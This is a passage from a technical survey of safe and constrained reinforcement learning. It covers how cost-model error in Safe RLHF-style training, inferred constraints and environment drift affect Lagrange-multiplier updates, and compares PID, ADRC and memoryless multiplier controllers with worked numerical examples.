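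The comparison error shrinks only for responses that the data cover. Its coefficient is about (e^c + e^(−c) + 2) √(XY), where c is the largest cost, X the number of prompts and Y the number of possible responses. The exponential arises because annotators almost always agree when two costs are far apart, so their choices provide little information about the size of the gap. With c = 5, 1,000 prompts and 1,000 possible responses per prompt, which is far fewer than real prompts have, the term for one response drops below 1 only after more than 20 billion comparisons involving it.

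A bound on the cost model's error requires annotators whose choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, comparisons that cover whatever the trained policy will write, and labels that set the zero point of the cost scale. It also requires a way to generalize between responses with a provable bound on the error, which the theorem avoids needing by treating every response separately. An ensemble of cost models would be less demanding, but it would miss errors that its members share.

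An online version of PD-DPO adds bonuses that favor responses the data do not cover, which encourages exploration rather than caution. The versions Du and colleagues ran on a language model use either a fixed multiplier or an existing cost model from the Safe RLHF project, so the theorem does not apply to them.

A simpler safeguard for a finished policy is to have people, rather than the cost model, judge the held-out responses. By Hoeffding's inequality, 4,000 judgments determine the share of harmful responses to within 1.7 percentage points at δ = 0.1. This bound accounts for all errors in the cost model but not for annotators' errors, and it holds only while users' prompts resemble the tested ones, which HC-RLHF also assumes.

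### Constraints from demonstrations

A learner can infer a constraint from an expert's demonstrations of safe behavior. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning alternates between training a policy under the current constraint and tightening the constraint wherever the policy earns more reward by doing something the expert avoids. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024) note in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that such methods usually assume a known reward, because many combinations of rewards and constraints explain the same demonstrations.

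Demonstrations do not determine the cost, even when the reward is known. Suppose the budget in example A is zero and the expert always takes the safe action, giving up 0.8 of reward each time. The risky action must then have a positive cost, but the expert's choice is equally consistent with a cost of 0.01 or 100. Knowing that the cost is positive is enough to enforce a strict prohibition, but enforcing an average-cost budget also requires knowing the size of the cost.

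*Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Li and Liu, 2024) estimates the whole set of cost functions that would make the expert's behavior optimal. It bounds the error of this set by the errors in the estimated transitions and expert policy. If a cost function is wrong by at most η per step, the expected total cost of any policy is wrong by at most η/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99 and η = 0.01, a margin of 1 would cover the error. The paper's bound guarantees only that the estimated set contains a cost function close to the true one, so a learner that picks a single function from the set may pick a different one.

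*Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Ganapathi Subramanian, Liu and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to using an upper-confidence cost. For each trajectory, a neural network outputs a Beta distribution over the fraction of people who would call it safe. At 90% confidence, the algorithm uses the tenth percentile of this distribution instead of the average. Starting from a uniform prior, nine safe verdicts and one unsafe verdict give an average of 0.83 and a tenth percentile of 0.69. With 90 safe and 10 unsafe verdicts, the figures are 0.89 and 0.85, so the gap shrinks as evidence accumulates. If the policy gets too little reward at the chosen confidence, the operator knows that more demonstrations are needed.

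In the real method, the network outputs the counts, so experiments are needed to check whether a stated confidence of 90% is accurate. At 70% confidence, the rate of constraint violations fell below 30% in four of five simulated robot tasks. In a test of confidence levels from 30% to 90%, higher levels led to fewer violations and less reward. These violation rates are only indirect evidence of whether the confidence levels are accurate, because the share of trajectories that break a constraint differs from the probability that the inferred constraint is strict enough.

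### Replacing the running multiplier

Pandit and colleagues also object to the multiplier itself. It needs tuning and, as Lu and colleagues also complain, its guarantees hold only on average over the policies of a run. Their method, CS-RLHF, uses a fixed weight λ and maximizes

E[R] − λ max(0, E[C] − τ).

They state that if λ ≥ R_max/ε, where R_max bounds the absolute value of the reward, the best policy for this objective earns at least as much reward as the best policy within budget and exceeds the budget by at most ε. The proof relies on the fact that the best policy exceeds the budget only if the extra reward at least offsets the penalty. But if rewards can be negative, the extra reward can reach 2R_max, so the condition should be λ ≥ 2R_max/ε.

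When a strictly safe policy exists, any λ above the best multiplier λ⋆ removes the violation completely, by the argument behind Stradi and colleagues' two-valued multiplier. In example A, any λ above 1.6 is enough. But λ⋆ is unknown, and Pandit and colleagues choose a moderate λ by experiment.

The gradient of the fixed penalty follows the same two-valued rule. The gradient switches between the two values based on a noisy estimate of the average cost, and CS-RLHF adds no margin for that noise.

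The cost model in CS-RLHF is a classifier trained on 2,500 responses labeled safe or unsafe, with scores between 0 and 1. This range fixes the zero point of the cost scale, limits how far a safe response can offset a harmful one, and provides the known bounds that Hoeffding's inequality requires. In human comparisons on 1,172 prompts, raters judged CS-RLHF less harmful than Safe RLHF 677 times and more harmful 455 times. Because CS-RLHF changed both the cost model and the penalty, this result does not show that the multiplier caused Safe RLHF's worse performance.

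The drift penalty weakens the objection about averages. Like added entropy, it makes the best policy unique for every value of the multiplier λ, so a fixed multiplier can be enough. In example A, with β = 0.1 and an even split as the reference, the best policy is the even split at λ = 1.6 and takes the risky action 62% of the time at λ = 1.5. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) use this property in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* to avoid running updates. They prove that the expected cost never rises as λ increases, so a binary search on a small set of prompts finds the right multiplier. They leave the language model unchanged, sample several responses to each prompt and return the one with the highest reward minus λ times cost. Their finite-sample guarantee covers the estimated multiplier but takes the cost model as given.

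## What happens to the multiplier when the cost estimate changes

The multiplier sets how heavily the policy's objective penalizes each unit of estimated cost, so it has to change when the estimate does. The estimate can change because the uncertainty bonus shrinks as data accumulate, because a developer retrains the cost model on new labels, or because the environment drifts and an action's true cost rises or falls. The multiplier usually moves to its new value in small steps.

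### The right price for each estimate

In example A, the risky action's extra reward is 0.8, so the right multiplier is 0.8 divided by the action's estimated cost, as long as that estimate is above the budget. A margin lowers the budget but doesn't change the estimate, so the right multiplier stays the same.

| Estimated cost | Right multiplier | Risky share | True cost per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
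| 0.2 | 0 | 100% | 0.50 |
| 0.3 | 2.67 | 83% | 0.42 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 50% | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 1.0 | 31% | 0.16 |

When the cost estimate is below the budget of 0.25, the constraint has no effect and the multiplier is zero. Just above 0.25, the right multiplier is almost 3.2, and it falls as the estimate rises further. A higher estimate can therefore require a higher or lower multiplier, depending on whether the increase crosses the budget.

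### The debt after a sudden change

Suppose the multiplier has settled at 1.0 under a cost estimate of 0.8, and the estimate then drops suddenly to the true value of 0.5. After the penalty, the risky action is now worth 0.5 and the safe action 0.2, so the agent takes the risky action every time. Each episode exceeds the budget by 0.25, so with a step size of 0.1 the multiplier rises by 0.025 per episode. It takes 24 episodes to reach 1.6, during which the agent accumulates a total violation of 6.

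By the accounting identity for multiplier updates, while the multiplier stays above zero, the total estimated excess after the change equals the rise in the multiplier divided by η. If the new estimate is correct, this total is the true violation, here 0.6/0.1 = 6, which accumulates while the multiplier rises to its new level. The step size η near 1/√K used in some theorems makes the violation larger. For 200,000 episodes, it gives a violation of 268 spread over about 1,070 consecutive episodes.

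Raising the cost estimate from 0.2 to 0.5 is worse. The multiplier starts at zero, so at η = 0.1 the agent accumulates 16 units of excess cost over 64 episodes as the multiplier rises, in addition to the excess it caused while the estimate was too low.

The opposite change, from 0.5 to 0.8, leaves the multiplier too high. The agent takes the safe action for 24 episodes and leaves 6 units of budget unused. If the true cost is still 0.5, it also earns 24 × 0.4 = 9.6 less reward than the best policy. If the estimate alternates between 0.5 and 0.8, each cycle adds 6 units of hard violation, while the signed sum of violations returns to its starting value.

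Suppose instead that the agent changes its policy gradually, and the multiplicative update has settled at a multiplier of 1.0 and a risky share of 31%. When the cost estimate drops to 0.5, that share has an estimated cost of only 0.16, so the multiplier falls at first, although it needs to rise. The risky share then climbs to 82% and, without damping, resumes swinging between 18% and 82% for the rest of the run.

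### Bonuses that shrink with data

A count-based bonus falls a little with every visit, and the savings it produces can cover the debt. While the risky action carries a bonus b, each risky episode costs b less than the multiplier update records. Therefore

true violation = (rise in the multiplier) / η − (sum of the bonuses in risky episodes).

Let c be the true cost of the risky action and G its extra reward, so that the right multiplier is G/(c + b). If the bonus is proportional to 1/√n, one more visit lowers it by about b/(2n), which raises the right multiplier by about Gb / (2n(c + b)²). Dividing by η gives the new debt from that visit. The debt is no larger than the saving b as soon as

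n ≥ G / (2η(c + b)²).

Since b is positive, n ≥ G/(2ηc²) is sufficient. In example A this means 1.6/η visits, or 16 visits at η = 0.1 and about 716 at η = 1/√200,000.

For example, a bonus of 3/√n equals 0.3 after 100 visits. Between 100 and 10,000 visits, the correct multiplier rises from 1.0 to 1.51. With a step size of η = 0.1, this rise adds 5.1 to the cumulative constraint violation, while the bonuses reduce cumulative cost by about 540. The agent therefore ends up far below its budget and earns less reward than it could have.

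The argument fails if the estimate changes rarely and by large amounts. Some algorithms refresh their estimates only when a visit count doubles, which cuts the bonus by a factor of √2 in one step. If the bonus falls from 0.3 to 0.21, the right multiplier rises from 1.0 to 1.12. The agent then takes the risky action about three times in a row at η = 0.1 and about 27 times at η = 0.01. The bonuses from the previous 100 visits have left 30 units of slack, which is enough to offset these actions in the signed sum of violations.

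*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* uses the doubling rule but avoids this burst because its multiplier settles inside the planning loop, before the agent acts. The method bases each new transition estimate only on data collected since the previous refresh, so the estimate can jump in either direction. A running multiplier would have to adjust to those jumps during real episodes.

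### Cost models retrained on new labels

Retraining can shift a cost model's scores, rescale them, or both. Adding a constant to every score acts like a margin on the cost limit and doesn't change the multiplier needed to produce a given policy. Multiplying every score by a factor divides that multiplier by the same factor.

The scale of a cost model trained on comparisons can change even if the responses stay the same. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a rise in annotators' agreement on a comparison from 73% to 88% doubles the implied cost difference. Clearer instructions to annotators could therefore double all the cost differences, and the right multiplier would halve. If the developer kept the old multiplier, the language model would become too cautious. If annotators were instead less consistent than before, the cost differences would shrink, and keeping the old multiplier would make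 the language model too permissive.

Many language-model experiments keep the cost model fixed during training. *BeaverTails* (2023), which introduced a dataset of human safety judgments, trained with static reward and cost models while the multiplier adapted. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the cost model that the Safe RLHF project released and keeps the multiplier between zero and a cap.

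Safe RLHF itself fits a new cost model in each of its three rounds, so the scores can change between rounds. The update that Dai and colleagues use works on the logarithm of the multiplier, which gives a different debt. Treating the small steps as continuous,

total excess score = (1/λ_before − 1/λ_after) / α,

where α is the learning rate. With α = 0.1, moving from 1.0 to 1.6 takes an excess of 3.75 instead of 6. But moving from 0.1 to 1.6 takes 94, compared with 15 for the ordinary update, so a stricter cost model has little effect at first if a round begins with a small multiplier.

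The moving average in the update delays the multiplier's reaction further if it still contains scores from the old cost model. Dai and colleagues split the penalty for drifting from the reference model equally between the reward and the cost, so its weight in the combined objective, reward minus λ times cost, is β(1 + λ)/2. When a new cost model pushes the multiplier up, the penalty also holds the language model closer to its reference.

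Users do not see the responses a language model writes during training, so the debt is harmless if training continues until the multiplier settles. It matters if a round ends before then, or if a robot is learning in the real world.

PbCRL, the algorithm of Li and colleagues, retrains its cost model at fixed intervals while the policy is learning. It initializes the multiplier once and carries its value through every update of the cost model. The convergence proof assumes that the cost model learns fastest, the policy more slowly and the multiplier most slowly of all, so the cost model has practically settled on the timescale of the multiplier's updates. In a finite run, however, a slower multiplier leads to more constraint violation or slack after each change to the cost model, because the total needed to move the multiplier is the change in its value divided by its learning rate.

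The final results still favor retraining. On the Goal task, where the cost limit was 20, the true cost ended at 22.7 with a cost model trained only beforehand and at 18.5 with retraining. On the Push task, where the limit was 35, the cost fell from 37.5 to 34.9 with retraining, but this drop is smaller than the spread between runs. Reward also fell, from 24.8 to 23.4 on Goal and from 3.8 to 3.2 on Push.

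Inverse constrained reinforcement learning changes the cost function each time it tightens the inferred constraint, which can raise or lower the correct multiplier. In example A, raising the cost estimate from 0.5 to 0.8 lowers the correct multiplier, so keeping the old one makes the agent too cautious. If tightening first identifies a seemingly harmless action as costly, as in the change from 0.2 to 0.5, the old multiplier is far too low.

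No one seems to have published measurements of these transitions, either for Safe RLHF's rounds or for inverse constrained methods. Li and colleagues' main results show costs and returns during training but not how the multiplier responds to each cost model update. An experiment would have to log the multiplier and the true cost through each retraining and compare keeping the multiplier with rescaling it, which could be done in a simulator with known costs.

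### Rescaling and restarting the multiplier

If all costs change by the same factor, dividing the multiplier by that factor removes the debt. In example A, the estimate falls from 0.8 to 0.5, so the multiplier becomes 1.0 × 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, which is the correct value. A developer who has retrained a cost model could score the same responses with both versions, fit a line to the new scores as a function of the old ones, and divide the multiplier by its slope.

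A bonus raises some cost estimates by a larger factor than others, so rescaling the multiplier when the bonus changes can give the wrong value. Suppose example A also includes the well-measured third action, with reward 0.9 and cost 0.5. While the risky action has an upper-confidence cost of 0.8, the agent spends its budget on the third action and the correct multiplier is 1.4. When the bonus disappears, the correct multiplier is 1.6. Rescaling 1.4 by the change in the risky action's estimate would give 2.24, and rescaling it by the change in the current policy's cost would leave it at 1.4.

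*Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) rescales the cost gradient automatically. At every policy update, the method multiplies the cost gradient by the length of the reward gradient divided by the length of the cost gradient. In example A this ratio is 0.8 divided by the estimated cost, so it makes the whole change in the weight on the cost, and the multiplier can stay at 1. With many parameters the two gradients point in different directions, and the right multiplier is only roughly constant. The ratio also becomes unreliable when the cost gradient is close to zero.

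Stooke and colleagues tested this on a simulated robot with rewards scaled by 0.1, 1 and 10. Learning was nearly identical at all three scales with the ratio, but differed greatly without it. Each run kept one scale throughout, so the experiment does not test a sudden change in scale during training.

Restarting the multiplier at zero is worse than keeping its current value. In the change from 0.8 to 0.5, it would raise the debt from 6 to 16. Restarting at the cap of H/ξ = 4 avoids the debt, but the agent then plays safe for 96 episodes and loses 38 units of reward. An agent with a model of its environment can avoid both the debt and the lost reward by running the multiplier updates in simulation until the multiplier settles.

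### Faster controllers

Another way to shorten the transition is to make the multiplier respond faster. Stooke and colleagues point out that the usual update adds up past excesses, which control engineers call integral control. They add a term proportional to the latest excess and a term for rising cost, which makes a PID controller (proportional, integral, derivative):

λ = max(0, K_P Δ + K_I I + K_D ∂).

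Here Δ is the latest cost minus the budget, I is the running sum of these differences with a floor at zero, and ∂ is the rise in cost since the last update, or zero if cost fell.

Setting K_I to 0.1, K_P to 1 and K_D to 0 in example A makes a safe episode lower the multiplier by an extra 0.25 for the next decision. While the cost estimate is 0.8, the integral part therefore settles near 1.25 instead of 1.0. After the estimate drops to 0.5, a risky episode raises the multiplier by an extra 0.25, so the integral part only has to reach 1.35. The agent takes the risky action about four times in a row instead of 24, then alternates between the two actions as before.

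A multiplier that responds quickly is also sensitive to noise. If the risky action has a cost of 0 or 1 with equal probability and the agent uses the measured cost of a single episode, the proportional term alone changes the multiplier by 1.0 between the two outcomes. Stooke and colleagues smooth the proportional and derivative terms for this reason. They also found that a very large K_I removes the swings in cost, but makes the multiplier jump between extremes and reduces the final reward.

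Their experiments used Safety Gym, where simulated robots seek a goal among hazards. With a proportional gain K_P of 0.25 or 1, most cost oscillations shrank to the noise level when the integral gain K_I was above 10⁻⁴, and returns stayed relatively high when K_I was below 10⁻¹. Across four tasks, with four runs per setting, the proportional term reduced, for a wide range of K_I, the total amount by which cost exceeded its limit.

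Later evidence is mixed. *Saute RL* (2022) found no significant difference between PID and ordinary multipliers, even after considerable tuning. In its Car Goal task, the average cost was 13.7 with PID and 16.7 without, but the worst 1% of episodes cost at least 83 with PID and 64 without. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, also object to PID's extra settings. They use a neural network to give every state its own multiplier and add a quadratic penalty on the violation. The penalty acts immediately, like a proportional term, while the multiplier catches up. Using a network makes it harder for the multiplier to catch up, because correcting it in one state also changes it in neighboring states, which can penalize safe states near a hazard.

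*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses active disturbance rejection control (ADRC), which estimates all unknown influences on the cost as one disturbance and compensates for it. The method also replaces the fixed budget d with a target r(t) that starts at the current cost and falls smoothly to d. Substituting the disturbance estimate into the formula merges it with the proportional, integral and derivative terms, so with a constant target the method is an ordinary PID controller. Compared with PID control, it adds the moving target and a rule for choosing the gains.

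The moving target is designed to allow some excess over the budget. If the cost starts at x₀ and is not yet changing, the target's total excess is 2(x₀ − d)/c_r, where c_r sets how fast the target falls. In example A, restarting the target after the drop to 0.5 with c_r = 0.1 would allow an excess of 5, nearly as much as the 6 under the ordinary multiplier. The benefit is a smoother path, which helps prevent further swings.

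Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, drop the multiplier's memory. Their method, SDLA, solves for a new multiplier from each batch of episodes. Between zero and its cap, the solution satisfies

λ = β (c̄ + m − d),

where c̄ is the average cost of the batch and m is a second average that gives more weight to episodes with a high reward minus λ times cost. The constant β sets the strength of the response. Since c̄ and m are usually similar, the penalty starts when the average cost is around half the budget. The method provably changes the multiplier by at most β times the change in the cost signal.

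A multiplier without memory builds up no debt, but it can leave a permanent error. In example A, both actions have the same penalized reward at the right multiplier, so m equals c̄. With a β of 4 and a cost estimate of 0.8, the multiplier at the budget is 1.0, which is correct. When the estimate drops to 0.5, the correct multiplier becomes 1.6, which requires an average cost of 0.325. A policy that settles there exceeds the budget by 0.075 in every episode, and after 80 episodes its total excess reaches 6, the same as the ordinary multiplier's debt. Yu and colleagues prove that a suitable β gives the exact optimum, but that β depends on the best multiplier, which depends on the cost estimate.

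The table gives the share of training updates or episodes in which each method exceeded its cost limit.

| Task and learning algorithm | Ordinary multiplier | PID | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| RacecarGoal, PPO | 81% | 72% | 47% (ADRC) |
| RacecarGoal, TRPO | 64% | 49% | 34% (ADRC) |
| RacecarGoal, DDPG | 71% | 72% | 68% (ADRC) |
| Ant, PPO | 39% | not run | 7% (SDLA) |
| Walker2d, PPO | 42% | not run | 13% (SDLA) |

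The ADRC results vary a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of about 22 percentage points for PPO on RacecarGoal. In a separate test on that task, the full method exceeded the limit 33% of the time, compared with 65% without the moving target and 54% without the observer gain, so the target seems to matter at least as much as the observer.

On Ant, SDLA earned almost the same reward as the ordinary multiplier (3,200 against 3,206) at a lower cost (19.7 against 22.5, with a limit of 25). Its multiplier changed about twelve times as much per update. A version that always began to penalize at half the limit exceeded the limit 25% of the time, so the adaptive part of the formula adds a benefit beyond that of penalizing early.

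All these experiments use fixed cost functions supplied by the simulator, so none of them tests a multiplier controller on a cost model that changes during training. The right multiplier still changes in these experiments, because the policy improves and its opportunities for reward shift.

### Environments that drift

When the environment drifts, the cost estimate can lag behind the true cost. Suppose the risky action's true cost rises from 0.5 to 0.8 after 10,000 visits, and the agent averages all its data. After another 10,000 visits the estimate is only 0.65. A 95% Hoeffding width is about 0.01, so the upper-confidence cost is about 0.66, still well below the true cost. The total error over those visits is about 0.3 × 10,000 × ln 2 ≈ 2,080 units, and an agent that updates its multiplier with estimated costs does not react to this error. Updating with measured costs keeps the signed violation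 bounded even though the planner still uses the stale estimate, because the accounting identity then applies to the true costs.

Theorists measure drift by the variation budget B, which sums the changes in rewards, costs and transition probabilities from each episode to the next, taking the largest change over all states and actions at each step. In example A, a change from 0.5 to 0.8 adds 0.3 to B whether it happens in one jump or is spread over a year.

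The standard remedy is to restart the estimates every D episodes. Ignoring constants, the estimation error is √D per period, which adds up to K/√D over K episodes. A change in the environment can corrupt the estimates until the next restart, which adds about BD. The two errors are equal at D = (K/B)^(2/3), which gives a total of order B^(1/3) K^(2/3). With K = 200,000 and B = 0.3, the best period is about 7,600 episodes.

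Wei and colleagues had already built restarts into Triple-Q, because its value tables must track the changing multiplier even in a fixed environment. *Provably Efficient Model-Free Algorithms for Non-stationary CMDPs* (Wei, Ghosh and colleagues, 2023) makes three changes to Triple-Q to handle an environment that drifts.

- A frame lasts K^0.6 / B^(2/3) episodes, so faster drift means more frequent restarts. For K = 200,000 and B = 0.3 a frame has about 3,400 episodes.
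- Both value tables return to their highest possible values at the start of each frame, along with the visit counts. In terms of cost, the agent again assumes that every action is free.
- Every update adds an extra bonus proportional to the largest drift expected within a frame.

The multiplier, which is the queue Z divided by a constant, carries over from frame to frame. Each restart pulls it down because the new frame begins with cost estimates that are too low. The proof compensates by increasing the margin by a factor of B^(1/3), which makes the signed violation zero once K is large enough. The theorem states the same threshold on K as for a fixed environment, but the proof requires one that is B^(5/3) times larger, or about 46 times for B = 10. Example B needed 3 × 10⁴⁸ episodes even without drift.

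Wei and colleagues compare their results with an earlier bound by Ding and Lavaei, who studied drifting problems with a method that learns a transition model. The comparison leaves out the dependence on problem size.

| Algorithm | Regret | Violation | Must know B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and Lavaei | B^(1/3) K^(3/4) | B^(1/3) K^(3/4) | Yes |
| Triple-Q with restarts | B^(1/3) K^(4/5) | Zero for large K | Yes |
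| The same, learning B | B^(1/3) K^(8/9) | Zero for large K | No |
| Linear features, with restarts | B^(1/4) K^(3/4) | Zero for large K | Yes |
| The same, learning B | B^(1/4) K^(7/8) | Zero for large K | No |

To learn B, the agent divides the run into epochs and tries a different guess in each one. A bandit algorithm chooses the guesses by learning which ones score best. An epoch that meets the constraint scores its reward plus a small weight times its utility. An epoch that violates it scores only the weighted utility, so large violations score worse than small ones. Each epoch starts a new copy of the primal-dual algorithm with the queue at zero. This happens about 227 times in a run of 200,000 episodes, and the margin has to cover the debt from every restart. With B = 1, example B meets the condition for zero violation only in runs of more than 10⁹⁴ episodes.

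In a grid-world simulation with a changing environment, the version given B satisfied the constraint, while ordinary Triple-Q and a method for changing environments without constraints did not. The theoretical guarantee requires that in every episode some policy satisfies the constraint with a fixed amount of slack, and it covers only the signed sum of violations.

Rewards can change too, and this also changes the right value of the multiplier. In *Near-Optimal Primal-Dual Algorithm for Learning Linear Mixture CMDPs with Adversarial Rewards*, Yu, Bae and Lee (2026) let an adversary choose the rewards of each episode while the constraint stays fixed. Each update shrinks the multiplier by a small fraction, which keeps it bounded without a cap or knowledge of the slack. Regret and violation are both of order √K, with no limit on how much the rewards vary.

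They also mix a little of the uniform policy into the current policy before every update, which guarantees each action a minimum probability. This helps the policy respond faster to the multiplier. If the gradual update in example A has pushed the safe action's probability down to one in a million, bringing it back to one half takes about 276 episodes with a multiplier of 2.6 and η = 0.1. Starting from a minimum of 1%, it takes about 92.
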